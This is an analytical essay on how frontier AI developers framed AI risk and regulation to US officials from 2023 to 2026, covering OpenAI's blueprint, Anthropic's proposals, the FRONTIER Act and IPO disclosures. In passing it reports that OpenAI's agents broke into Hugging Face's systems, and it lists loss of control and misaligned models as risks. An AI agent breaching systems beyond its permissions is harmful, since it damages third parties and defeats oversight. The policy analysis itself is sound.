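In 2023 Zuckerberg told senators that Meta would reconsider openness if superintelligence were near. In his 2026 essay he expected great changes soon and still argued for openness, now as a safeguard. He could answer that Muse Glimmer, the open model Meta announced the same day, can run on a personal computer and is nowhere near superintelligence. That summer he also told his staff that work on AI agents was going more slowly than he had planned. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said Zuckerberg had meant the whole industry, according to The Decoder. If so, Zuckerberg was more confident about AI's pace in the public essay than he was with employees.

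### Nvidia's case is mostly private

Nvidia mainly sells the chips that frontier developers use, so its record can't refute a hypothesis about frontier developers. The company still matters because commentators often count it as part of "the AI industry" and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has unusual access to officials.

Little of what Huang tells them is public. He met Republican senators behind closed doors in December 2025, and most of those who attended wouldn't discuss it. One senator who attended, Mike Rounds, told Fortune (2025) that they had a "general discussion" about the state of AI. In June 2026 Huang declined to testify at a public hearing on AI, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). In a later Senate Banking Committee release, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that he had found time for a private dinner with Senate Republicans.

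Huang's position on one danger is clear. In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its powerful open model Kimi K3, he defended Chinese open models in an interview and said American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use them, according to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). A week later he tried to calm officials' concerns about such models in Washington, where he met Warner, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models* (2026). This supports the deflation critique if the concerns were justified. But in his public statements from these visits, he never presses officials to act because transformative AI is close, so the asymmetry doesn't describe him either.

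### Microsoft, Google and xAI

Microsoft moved in the same direction as OpenAI. In September 2023 its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should require "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure. By March 2025 its requests to the White House were mainly about infrastructure. On risk, Google's filing that month contained only an acknowledgement.

More than anyone else, Musk, who runs xAI, treated the danger of AI and the timing of regulation as separate questions. Around the September 2023 forum he said there was a chance AI could end the world, but he told reporters as he left that Congress wasn't ready to regulate it, according to PYMNTS's *What Big Tech Said in Closed-Door Senate Forum on AI*. Less than a year later he backed SB 1047.

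### Why "the industry" is a poor unit

Averaging the five companies' March 2025 positions would make the industry appear to lean towards the asymmetry, although only OpenAI and Anthropic showed it. Weighting by number of lobbyists would be even more misleading, because the US Chamber of Commerce would then count for more than any developer.

Trade associations add another difficulty, because a company can endorse a rule that its association opposes. The association may be following other members, or it may be doing work the company would rather not do under its own name, and outsiders usually can't tell which. The closest example is Meta. In 2025 it praised SB 53, a disclosure law, while CCIA, a trade association it belongs to, asked for a veto of the RAISE Act. The two positions are compatible, since only RAISE banned risky releases at the time, but someone who read only CCIA's letter wouldn't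 have learned that Meta supported SB 53.

At a panel in December 2026, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said lawmakers first needed to define what an independent audit would measure and by what standards, Keith reports. His point is reasonable, but under the coding rule it counts as deferring the duty. Google also belongs to CCIA, and in 2023 its DeepMind lab had backed independent evaluation before release. Attributing Schruers's caution to Google, or DeepMind's support to CCIA, would misstate their positions.

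Companies and associations also use the same words for different requests. CCIA's Schruers wanted a "harmonized national approach". Anthropic wanted a national standard, and Amodei accepted in 2025 that it could supersede state laws, but only once it existed. A survey question about support for one federal standard would group Anthropic and CCIA together.

Joint letters are better evidence because each signatory chose to sign, but they may not reflect a company's other positions. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed a letter that Huang organised in July 2026 to support open models. That same week, Axios had listed OpenAI among the American developers lobbying Washington to shut out Chinese ones.

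The table below leaves out the mandatory rules that some companies proposed in 2026. "Thin" marks scores based on extracts, press reports or a single remark.

| Company | Period | Combination | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2023–2024 | Both urgencies | Senate testimony, October 2024 post |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Capability urgency, risk acknowledgement | White House filing |
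| Anthropic | June 2025 | Both urgencies | Amodei's article |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | Risk urgency | Transparency proposal |
| OpenAI | May 2023 | Risk urgency | Altman's answer to Kennedy |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | Capability urgency, risk acknowledgement | White House filing |
| Google | 2023 | Possibly risk urgency | Thin: researchers' comparison |
| Google | March 2025 | Risk acknowledgement | White House filing |
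| Microsoft | September 2023 | Risk urgency | Thin: one reported request |
| Microsoft | March 2025 | Neither | Thin: extracts from its filing |
| Meta | September 2023 | Neither | Zuckerberg's remarks, LeCun's testimony |
| Meta | March 2025 | Neither | Thin: extracts from its filing |
| Meta | August 2026 | Capability urgency | Thin: press report of a public essay |
| Nvidia | December 2025 – July 2026 | Neither | Thin: mostly private meetings |
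| xAI | September 2023 | Risk acknowledgement | Thin: Musk's reported remarks |
| xAI | August 2024 | Risk urgency | Thin: one post by Musk |

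## Did the 2026 calls for mandatory rules end the asymmetry?

OpenAI's public requests to Washington stopped fitting the asymmetry in June 2026, when it asked Congress for enforceable duties on frontier developers, including itself. Anthropic had already asked for binding rules, and that month it asked for stronger ones. Google changed its position less. OpenAI has since backed one provision of the leading federal bill but has not asked for a regulator that could keep a model off the market.

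### OpenAI's June blueprint

OpenAI published its "blueprint for a federal framework" in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Khan (2026) reprinted the text with comments on each provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. OpenAI wanted Congress to make developers test for severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, guard unreleased model weights and hire an outside auditor every year. Companies that failed to comply would face "enforceable consequences". The blueprint named the dangers as cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI.

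This counts as risk urgency, although OpenAI didn't say who would impose the consequences. It also counts as capability urgency, because OpenAI told officials that it already saw early signs of recursive self-improvement and that democracies had a "narrowing window" to build institutions. In March 2025 it had used a similar forecast to argue for investment and for relief from state law.

The most ambitious provision is a compulsory evaluation of the most capable models before release by CAISI, the federal testing centre. OpenAI put this off until CAISI has "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", much as Anthropic had put off its testing duty in March 2025. Khan's main finding is that CAISI could then recommend changes but could not block a release. If it missed its deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without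 penalty.

Suppose the deadline were 60 days and three developers submitted models at once. If CAISI could finish only two evaluations by then, the third model could go on sale without one, so the requirement would weaken as the agency's workload grew. Khan suggests giving the agency a time-limited extension instead. She estimates that a House draft released that week implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its budget. She thinks hiring would be a harder problem than funding, because AI companies can pay experts more.

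Khan accepts that there is a legitimate reason not to put a single government censor between a company and its release, and she thinks disclosure and liability would work for most risks. They are weakest against catastrophes, since suing a developer after an attack doesn't undo the attack. On liability, OpenAI's blueprint opposed "blanket safe harbors", but Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that in April the company had supported an Illinois bill to limit when people could sue developers over catastrophic harm. The two positions are just about compatible, because the bill gave no protection to developers that acted recklessly.

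A comprehensive federal framework would override state laws on frontier safety once it was "in place", a condition that OpenAI (2026) repeated in its policy agenda. OpenAI's wording could mean either enacted or working. If it means enacted, Congress could override SB 53, California's law, years before CAISI had any method for measuring loss of control. If it means working, California would keep its law until CAISI had such a method. Khan regards the possible gap between enactment and a working framework as the plan's most serious hazard.

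### Who could stop a release?

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published a framework modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, alongside Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. As Khan describes the plan, the government could block a model that failed its tests, or reverse a release. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei wanted the regulator to have the power to block from its first day. The plan is much stronger than Anthropic's disclosure proposal of July 2025, and closer to the licence that Altman described to senators in 2023.

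In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which US brokers fund and a federal agency supervises. Axios reports that the body's pre-release reviews of models would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling in the market. Compulsory reviews would be a strong binding rule, but Hassabis deferred them, so his proposal counts as risk acknowledgement. It still goes further than Google's March 2025 filing, which described no compulsory stage.

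Altman also argued in the Financial Times for a US-led international forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Countries and companies would have to comply to access frontier models and markets. The idea resembles OpenAI's 2023 proposal for a body like the UN's nuclear watchdog. Losing access could hurt a company more than a fine, but governments would first have to create the forum.

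Axios concluded that all three men thought frontier AI needed regulation as soon as possible. They agreed on the diagnosis and on outside testing, but their plans differed in how tightly they would bind developers. Amodei's plan would let the agency stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. Hassabis's plan would let developers decline the review at first, and OpenAI's blueprint would let them publish CAISI's objections and release the model anyway.

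### The September requests

On 9 September, a week after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Lehane called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. The duties would fall on a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". He went beyond the blueprint by saying the law should make developers monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and show that their safeguards work. He also wanted governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but he didn't say who would apply those standards or what the penalty would be. For the federal framework, he referred readers to the blueprint, under which nobody can block a release.

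Some coverage overstated the request. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* listed compulsory alignment evaluations before deployment among OpenAI's demands. In his post, Lehane wrote that OpenAI had introduced such an evaluation for Astra before wider use inside the company, but he did not ask Congress to require it of anyone.

The four California bills that OpenAI endorsed that day are also of limited relevance because, as Lehane describes them, none would require a frontier developer to do anything about a catastrophic risk. SB 813 would set up a process for designating organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors. AB 1864 would make gene-synthesis companies follow federal screening standards. SB 1119 would bind AI companies, but its purpose is to protect children who use companion chatbots.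 The bills' status that day is unclear, because Lehane wrote that all four were on their way to Governor Newsom, while The Next Web reported that he had signed two of them the day before.

Three days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between developers on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. Taken alone, these steps are risk acknowledgement, because a developer could ignore them without breaking any law. The binding rule Amodei requested was the same one he had requested in June.

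On 15 September OpenAI backed a provision of the FRONTIER Act that would make leading developers embed independent evaluators, according to *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. This is the best evidence that OpenAI had changed, because the provision was in a pending bill and carried a fine. But it was only one provision of the bill, and another would let the government suspend a model.

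The White House accord of 29 September was voluntary. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. Meta had asked for no binding rule on frontier risk, while Anthropic wanted an agency that could block releases. Since both signed the same text, a company's signature is weak evidence of its position.

| Request | Who is covered | Could a regulator stop a release? | On breach | State laws | Result |
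| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | Most capable models, no threshold given | No | "Enforceable consequences" | Give way once a federal framework is in place | Both urgencies |
| Anthropic's framework, June | Frontier models | Yes | Government blocks or reverses the release | Prefers one national system | Risk urgency |
| Hassabis, July | Frontier models | Not at first | Nothing at first, later loss of market access | Prefers one national system | Risk acknowledgement |
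| OpenAI, 9 September | A "handful" of laboratories | No, under the June plan | Not specified | Continue until Congress acts | Both urgencies |
| Amodei's essay, September | Developers that take part | No | No legal penalty | Unaffected | Risk acknowledgement |
| White House accord, September | Six signatories | No | No legal penalty | Unaffected | Risk acknowledgement |

The scores for Anthropic's framework and Hassabis's proposal rest on Khan's and Axios's accounts of them.

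### OpenAI in March 2025 and September 2026

| Subject | March 2025 filing | September 2026 post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How near? | US industry "approaches" AGI | AI speeds up some AI research, but fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" |
| Danger | Chinese AI, with one bullet on cyber and CBRN | Misaligned models, offensive cyber capabilities, AI-enabled biological threats |
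| Federal role | "Purely voluntary and optional" partnership | Mandatory regulation |
| States | Preemption of rules on frontier model security | Should "raise the bar" until Congress acts |
| American leadership | China is determined to overtake the US | The US cannot win "on capability alone" |

OpenAI used American leadership to argue for lighter rules in 2025 and for strong safeguards in 2026. Lehane's 2026 argument, which OpenAI could also have made in 2025, was that strong safeguards help America lead because people and governments won't adopt technology they don't trust.

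Lehane admits that OpenAI "did not endorse" some of the four California bills in the past, and says it reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities we have seen". His admission doesn't cover the voluntary partnership that OpenAI had proposed to the White House. A wire report, NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*, states that OpenAI had previously lobbied against some of the four bills. If so, "did not endorse" understates its opposition. Neither Lehane nor the report specifies which bills.

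It is harder to tell whether OpenAI changed its mind about preemption. Lehane's post never uses the word. He wrote that states could create a national baseline for Congress to codify, and that harmonising their laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place". But the blueprint he recommends would override state laws on the risks it covers, and he didn't withdraw that part.

### Why did OpenAI change?

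OpenAI says it changed its position because AI became more capable. Lehane cites the company's finding that AI agents can now do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. That is a good reason to want rules, but OpenAI had told the White House in March 2025 to expect fast progress. If progress went as forecast, it doesn't explain why the company switched from supporting voluntary cooperation to supporting mandatory regulation. OpenAI would have to add that progress was faster than it expected, or that it had underestimated the danger.

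NDTV's report connects the September call to security incidents, especially the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. These incidents can't explain why OpenAI first asked for mandatory rules, because it did so in June. But they fit the duties it later added to its proposal, which were to monitor models during development and to notify organisations whose security those models get past. Those duties would cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

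Public opinion is consistent with the timing of the calls. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey from earlier that year in which 65% of Americans, and 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, Lau and colleagues report. A company that expected this might ask for rules before a less friendly Congress wrote them. But public opinion doesn't explain the details of what companies asked for, since the survey didn't cover whether an evaluator should be able to block a release.

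The federal government had also begun to intervene without a statute. According to Axios, officials worried about cyberattacks restricted or delayed access to frontier models twice that summer, first to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A developer in that position might well prefer a law with deadlines and a right to a hearing. That preference probably explains the later requests better than it explains the June blueprint.

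Planned share offerings could encourage companies to ask for a law, because investors like settled rules. But investors would dislike a regulator that could delay a company's main product. Audits without the power to block a release would satisfy both concerns. OpenAI's requests are consistent with this, but that doesn't show that an offering caused them, and Lehane's post doesn't mention one.

Critics also suspect that OpenAI wants rules that would cost its rivals more than they cost OpenAI. The Next Web points out that OpenAI asked for things a rich laboratory already does, while a smaller company would have to build a department to do them. Khan argues more narrowly that audits and evaluations would add a cost for any start-up trying to reach the frontier. Lehane answers that the rules should not apply to start-ups or small developers. This exemption deals with most of the objection, but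 not with Khan's version, because a company that grows into a frontier developer would lose it just as it began to compete with OpenAI.

The timing suggests a combination of these explanations. Faster progress and public opinion could both have influenced OpenAI by June, and the summer's incidents and federal interventions probably led it to ask for more in September. No published document yet shows how much each factor mattered inside the company.

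### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill closest to these requests began on 4 June as a 269-page discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After seven weeks of comments, the two introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which has three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

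The bill would apply to any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duty:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on the capabilities and risks of each new model, and tell a new Commerce Department official about critical safety incidents.
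- Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit.
- Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed verifier with access to their records at any time.

A developer that broke these duties would face a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day.

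Under the bill, developers could release a model without permission, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend one that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it. A first order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. This power is weaker than the one Amodei wanted, because release is the default, but stronger than anything in OpenAI's blueprint. The bill would also protect developers by preventing any other federal official from restricting a model on those grounds by another route.

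The July version barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office wrote that the clause was aimed at statutes such as SB 53 and RAISE, although the word "new" suggests that existing laws would survive. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supported the bill, wanted Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.

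On 19 November Trahan changed the clause to floor preemption, so state laws more protective than the bill would survive. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that she had released an outline but not the full text. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties on recursive self-improvement, according to Lau and colleagues' summary of a Politico report. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

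She may not need him in the House, where Democrats will have at least 259 seats in January. They will have 56 in the Senate, short of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster. A bill that Congress has not passed by then lapses and needs a sponsor to reintroduce it, so companies will have a new chance to support or oppose it.

### Which companies support the revised bill?

Neither Broadband Breakfast nor Lau and colleagues name a frontier developer that supports the rewrite. The July version had little open support from developers either. The people who praised it in *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, came from nine organisations, none of which develops frontier models. TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, welcomed "the continued evolution of the conversation" but did not endorse the bill. OpenAI supported the evaluator provision two months before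 the move to floor preemption, so its support doesn't show what it thinks of the change.

In September OpenAI also endorsed three biosecurity bills, The Straits Times reported: the Scale Biology Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Web of Biological Data Act. The last two appear from their names to deal with data rather than duties on developers.

CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, continued to argue for one national standard. At the December panel that Keith reported on, Schruers gave the example of laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the use of the personal data needed for those checks. These requirements do conflict, but the example is a poor argument for overriding state laws on frontier safety. The July version of the FRONTIER Act already exempted laws protecting minors.

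Leading the Future, the super PAC that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman helps fund, was still campaigning against state AI rules in September. The Next Web reported that the super PAC had pledged $5 million in the Florida governor's race. OpenAI was endorsing state bills that same month. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor a strict bill could reasonably give more weight to the super PAC's opposition than to OpenAI's endorsement.

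### What would show that the change is real?

While Trahan is still writing the text, a developer that wants binding rules for their own sake should support the FRONTIER Act with floor preemption, which would let states keep stricter laws. The developer would be giving up much of what companies have said they want from a federal law, which is relief from differing state rules. A company could oppose the floor in good faith, since some people sincerely believe in one national standard. But if a company backs the bill only on the condition that it cancels stricter state laws, a coder should record that as asking for a trade.

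The power to suspend a model is a harder test for OpenAI than audits, which it already supports. In its blueprint, OpenAI argued against letting CAISI block releases, but it could keep that position and still accept an emergency power that a court can review. Anthropic has already asked for a stronger power, so its test is whether it would support the weaker bill when the alternative was no federal law, as it did with SB 53 in California.

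If the bill passes, much will still depend on how the Commerce Department implements it. The department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing verifiers, and it could later raise the thresholds for which developers the law covers. A company could praise the law and then ask for vague requirements, friendly verifiers or a higher threshold. It would have to make at least some of these requests in public comments, which anyone could compare with what it said in 2026.

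## Why would a company press one message and mute the other?

OpenAI asked the Senate for AI licensing in 2023, offered the White House voluntary cooperation in 2025 and asked Congress for mandatory rules in 2026. It wanted to sell AI the whole time, so the profit motive alone can't explain the changes. At least five explanations could account for what companies tell officials, and one of them predicts the opposite asymmetry.

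### Five explanations

The most obvious reason is commercial interest. If officials believe that transformative AI is close, a company has a better chance of getting electricity, chips, government contracts and relief from copyright law. Binding rules cost money and can delay a product. In *The White House AI Action Plan*, Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, told AI researchers in mid-2025 that companies were distracting Washington with side issues, such as a tax credit OpenAI wanted for training people to heat and cool data centres. This didn't surprise him, because he thinks companies have little choice but to serve their shareholders.

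On this account, a company should resist any rule that is both costly and likely to pass, whoever is in office. It is less clear what the company should say about danger, because such talk can help both sales and people who sue. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or hyping its products as so good that they're bad, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Chakravorti (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company listed among its risks that plaintiffs could cite its public statements about AI's dangers.

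A second possibility is that companies adapt to the officials in office. If so, they would change their requests soon after an election and ask for different things from officials with different views. Companies have reasons to do this. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its safety positions could bring investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. Anthropic also said it expected to keep speaking out, so the incentive alone doesn't show that it gave in to political pressure.

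Executives might also sincerely believe that America is in a race with China and that regulation would make America lose. If so, they would oppose domestic rules that slow them down under any president, but support measures that slow China, such as chip controls. They should also be willing to accept limits that bind both countries.

Or a company might sincerely believe that rules are premature, because nobody yet knows how to test for the dangers or what form they will take. A company that believes this should say what is missing and help supply it. It should also make firmer requests as the evidence improves.

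The last explanation is that a large company wants rules because they would burden smaller rivals, which can less easily afford lawyers and auditors. This would explain why the company presses risk urgency, but not why it would mute either message. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, makes a related charge, that Anthropic backs the state safety bills it prefers, and gives the example that it opposed SB 1047 and endorsed the far weaker SB 53. That is unfair to Anthropic, which had concluded by August 2024 that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The example also fits the theory poorly, because a company that wanted to burden its rivals should have preferred the stricter bill.

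### Telling them apart

| Explanation | Requests for rules | After a change of administration | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial interest | Muted, unless the rules are cheap or unlikely to pass | Little change | Support for a costly bill that might pass |
| Adaptation to officials | Match the officials' own views | Change soon | The same request to friendly and hostile officials |
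| Belief in the race | Muted at home, firm on exports to China | Little change | Opposition to chip controls |
| Belief that rules are premature | Weak at first, then firmer | Little change | Requests that weaken over time |
| Burdening rivals | Pressed | Little change | Support for exempting small developers |

All three developers with a known position in 2023 had softened it by March 2025, two months after President Trump took office. They seem to have adapted to the new administration, and Google came close to saying so when it welcomed the change of direction. But OpenAI had already opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, when Joe Biden was president. A year later, California had a much weaker bill pending, SB 53, than one its legislature had already passed. A company that simply told officials what they wanted to hear would have endorsed SB 53, but OpenAI asked California for another way to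 comply with state requirements.

The idea that companies adapt their message to the administration in power fits Anthropic's March 2025 filing better, because the filing was more hesitant than the request Anthropic made before the new administration took office. But by June 2025 Amodei was asking the same White House for binding rules, so any adaptation was brief.

The belief that rules are premature doesn't easily explain why OpenAI's and Anthropic's requests became weaker between 2023 and early 2025, even as the models improved and the forecast dangers got closer. It fits Meta better in 2023, when its chief scientist told senators that human-level AI was far off. It is also consistent with the firmer requests that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026.

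Commercial interest could explain even Altman's request for licences in 2023. No licensing bill was close to passing then, and OpenAI opposed the first serious bill to contain some of what he had described. A company following its interests can support a rule that is unlikely to pass soon and oppose one that might, which fairly describes OpenAI's record up to 2025. It is harder to explain why OpenAI backed the evaluator provision of the FRONTIER Act, a pending bill with fines attached, in September 2026. The various pressures on OpenAI that year might account for the change, but commercial interest explains little if it can be made to fit every reversal.

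As for burdening rivals, both OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed exempting small developers, which is hard to square with a plan to crush start-ups.

### Does racing China require fewer rules?

The race argument has three premises: the country that builds the most capable AI first gets a lasting advantage, rules slow its developers down, and the extra speed does more for national security than the rules would. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Abiri (2025) calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that all three premises are false. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that national security is the right goal, and asks whether cutting rules serves it.

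He first argues that leads in AI don't last, because software spreads quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. This is a good reply to anyone who expects that moving faster for a few months through deregulation will secure decades of dominance. But someone who believes in the race could use the same figures to argue that the United States shouldn't delay at all. A gap in test scores is also an uncertain guide to a military or economic lead.

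Abiri responds to the second premise by arguing that well-designed rules often help innovation because they give companies and investors more certainty. Much of the research he draws on, as he acknowledges, concerns environmental regulation, and AI may be different. His argument is convincing for a law like SB 53, since the largest developers already did most of what it requires. It is less convincing for a rule that lets a regulator delay a model's release. Supporters of such a rule have to argue that the delay is justified.

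The third reply is the most important. Abiri argues that deregulation makes a country less secure, first through cyberattacks and information warfare, later by spreading the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually by encouraging countries to deploy AI they can't control. A pathogen designed with help from an American model would be as deadly as one designed with a foreign model. American rules can't remove the whole danger, since an attacker could use a Chinese model instead, but that is a reason to seek matching rules in China rather than leave American models unregulated.

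China's 2023 measures on generative AI dropped the blanket licensing that a draft had proposed, and Abiri treats this as a Chinese version of the same sacrifice. But the measures kept compulsory security assessments and algorithm filings. Beijing evidently thought it could compete and still impose duties on developers, which weakens the argument made to Congress that any duty means defeat. Brakel says many companies tell Washington something like this, portraying government action as surrender to China. Not every company does, since Anthropic had asked for chip controls and, conditionally, for compulsory testing.

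Abiri thinks the argument is bad and survives because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want simple stories. Even if he is right, the executives who use it may be sincere, because people often believe bad arguments, especially convenient ones.

A company's statements about other kinds of regulation are better evidence of its sincerity. Abiri cites the notes Zuckerberg carried into a 2018 Senate hearing, which included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The hearing took place more than four years before ChatGPT's release, and breaking up Facebook had nothing to do with AI safety. Zuckerberg may have believed the warning, but a company that gives the same reason for opposing very different measures probably has some other reason too.

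The belief that America must beat China doesn't by itself explain why a company mutes risk urgency, because an executive can hold that belief and still want rules. Amodei told senators in 2023 that pausing American AI would hand power to adversaries, and Abiri includes this among the statements that encourage acceleration. In the same testimony, Amodei asked for compulsory safety tests and accepted that they might slow development.

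### What companies tell investors

A company that leaves a danger out of a letter to the White House usually breaks no law. But if a public company leaves a material risk out of its annual report, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can take action against it and shareholders can sue. A risk is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would care about it. Comparing what companies tell the government with what they tell investors could therefore show whether they describe dangers more fully when they could face legal action for omitting them.

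In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 American public companies for AI-related words. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% in reports for 2020 to 43% in reports for 2024. Most of the growth came after 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. About a quarter of companies named AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their business.

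The researchers then read 444 sentences about risk in reports from 50 companies. These included the ten largest listed technology companies, among them Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The average report contained 11 sentences on legal risks, such as new regulation and lawsuits, and eight on competitive risks, such as falling behind. It had five on harms to society and two on reputation. Cyberattacks and fraud were among the most common social harms, and the technology companies tended to attribute such harms to misuse by others. None of the 50 companies disclosed a risk from dangerous capabilities in AI systems themselves.

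That last finding has several limits. The sample has only 50 companies, most of which sell things like packaging, bank loans or helium. OpenAI and Anthropic were private and filed no annual reports. The larger problem is that the law requires companies to disclose only what could hurt them, so a company could sincerely expect a catastrophe and leave it out if it thought others would bear the losses. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues make a similar point, and add that fear of liability may discourage frank descriptions of risk. The study is good evidence that companies worry about regulation as a cost, but it doesn't show what frontier developers believe about danger.

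Anthropic's filing of 26 October 2026 for its initial public offering (IPO) had 335 pages, 93 of them about risk factors, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News. SpaceX had earlier used 38 of more than 250 pages for risk factors. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI without enough safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also told investors it couldn't guarantee it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. That admission is a decent argument for having someone outside the company check its decisions.

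The page count is weak evidence of candour, though, because listing a risk protects a company if the risk comes true. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and playing down the danger "quite a lot", since it mentioned existential risk only briefly. Chakravorti objects that the filing covers the harm AI could do to shareholders but leaves out the harm it could do to everyone else. Both objections could be true of a filing with 93 pages of warnings.

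One part of the filing does help an official. Anthropic told investors that a serious accident at any frontier developer could provoke "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt Anthropic's business. Four months earlier, it had asked the government for the power to block its models. The two statements don't conflict, because a rule can be good for the public and expensive for the company. If anything, the warning makes the request more believable, although the rules Anthropic feared after an accident might be harsher than the ones it had asked for.

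OpenAI has published no such document. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, but Altman has signalled that the listing won't go ahead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Press accounts of a paper that OpenAI showed investors earlier that year, such as Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*, mention lawsuits, chip supplies and the company's dependence on Microsoft. They don't give the full list of risks, so they aren't evidence that OpenAI left anything out. *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company will now have to file annual reports, which anyone can compare with its letters to officials.

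### How much should an official believe?

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied what a listener can learn from a speaker who has something to gain. They showed that "cheap talk", meaning statements that require no sacrifice to make and that the listener can't check, can still carry rough information, but gets vaguer as the speaker's interests move away from the listener's.

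Suppose the right level of public investment in AI lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. The official wants to match it, while the company, which knows the right level, wants 0.1 more. If the official believed exact figures, the company would overstate the right level by 0.1, so the official can't trust them. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the most informative arrangement has just two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The official responds with the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A company that knows the right level is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between those two responses, so it gains nothing by switching messages. If the company wanted at least 0.25 more than the right level, the official would learn nothing from its messages.

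Governments could hardly check OpenAI's statement in March 2025 that the American AI sector "approaches" AGI, because OpenAI didn't define AGI or say how far away it was. Anthropic's report that its model was getting better at helping with biological weapons was easier to check, because government testers had examined the model too.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied checkable statements in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). In their model, a speaker can withhold facts but can't lie about them. A sceptical listener who knows what the speaker could have revealed will assume the worst about anything left out, so the speaker does better by revealing everything. An official who knows that a company has tested whether its model can help with pathogens, but hears nothing about the results, should therefore suspect that they are bad. The official can't draw that inference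 without knowing about the test.

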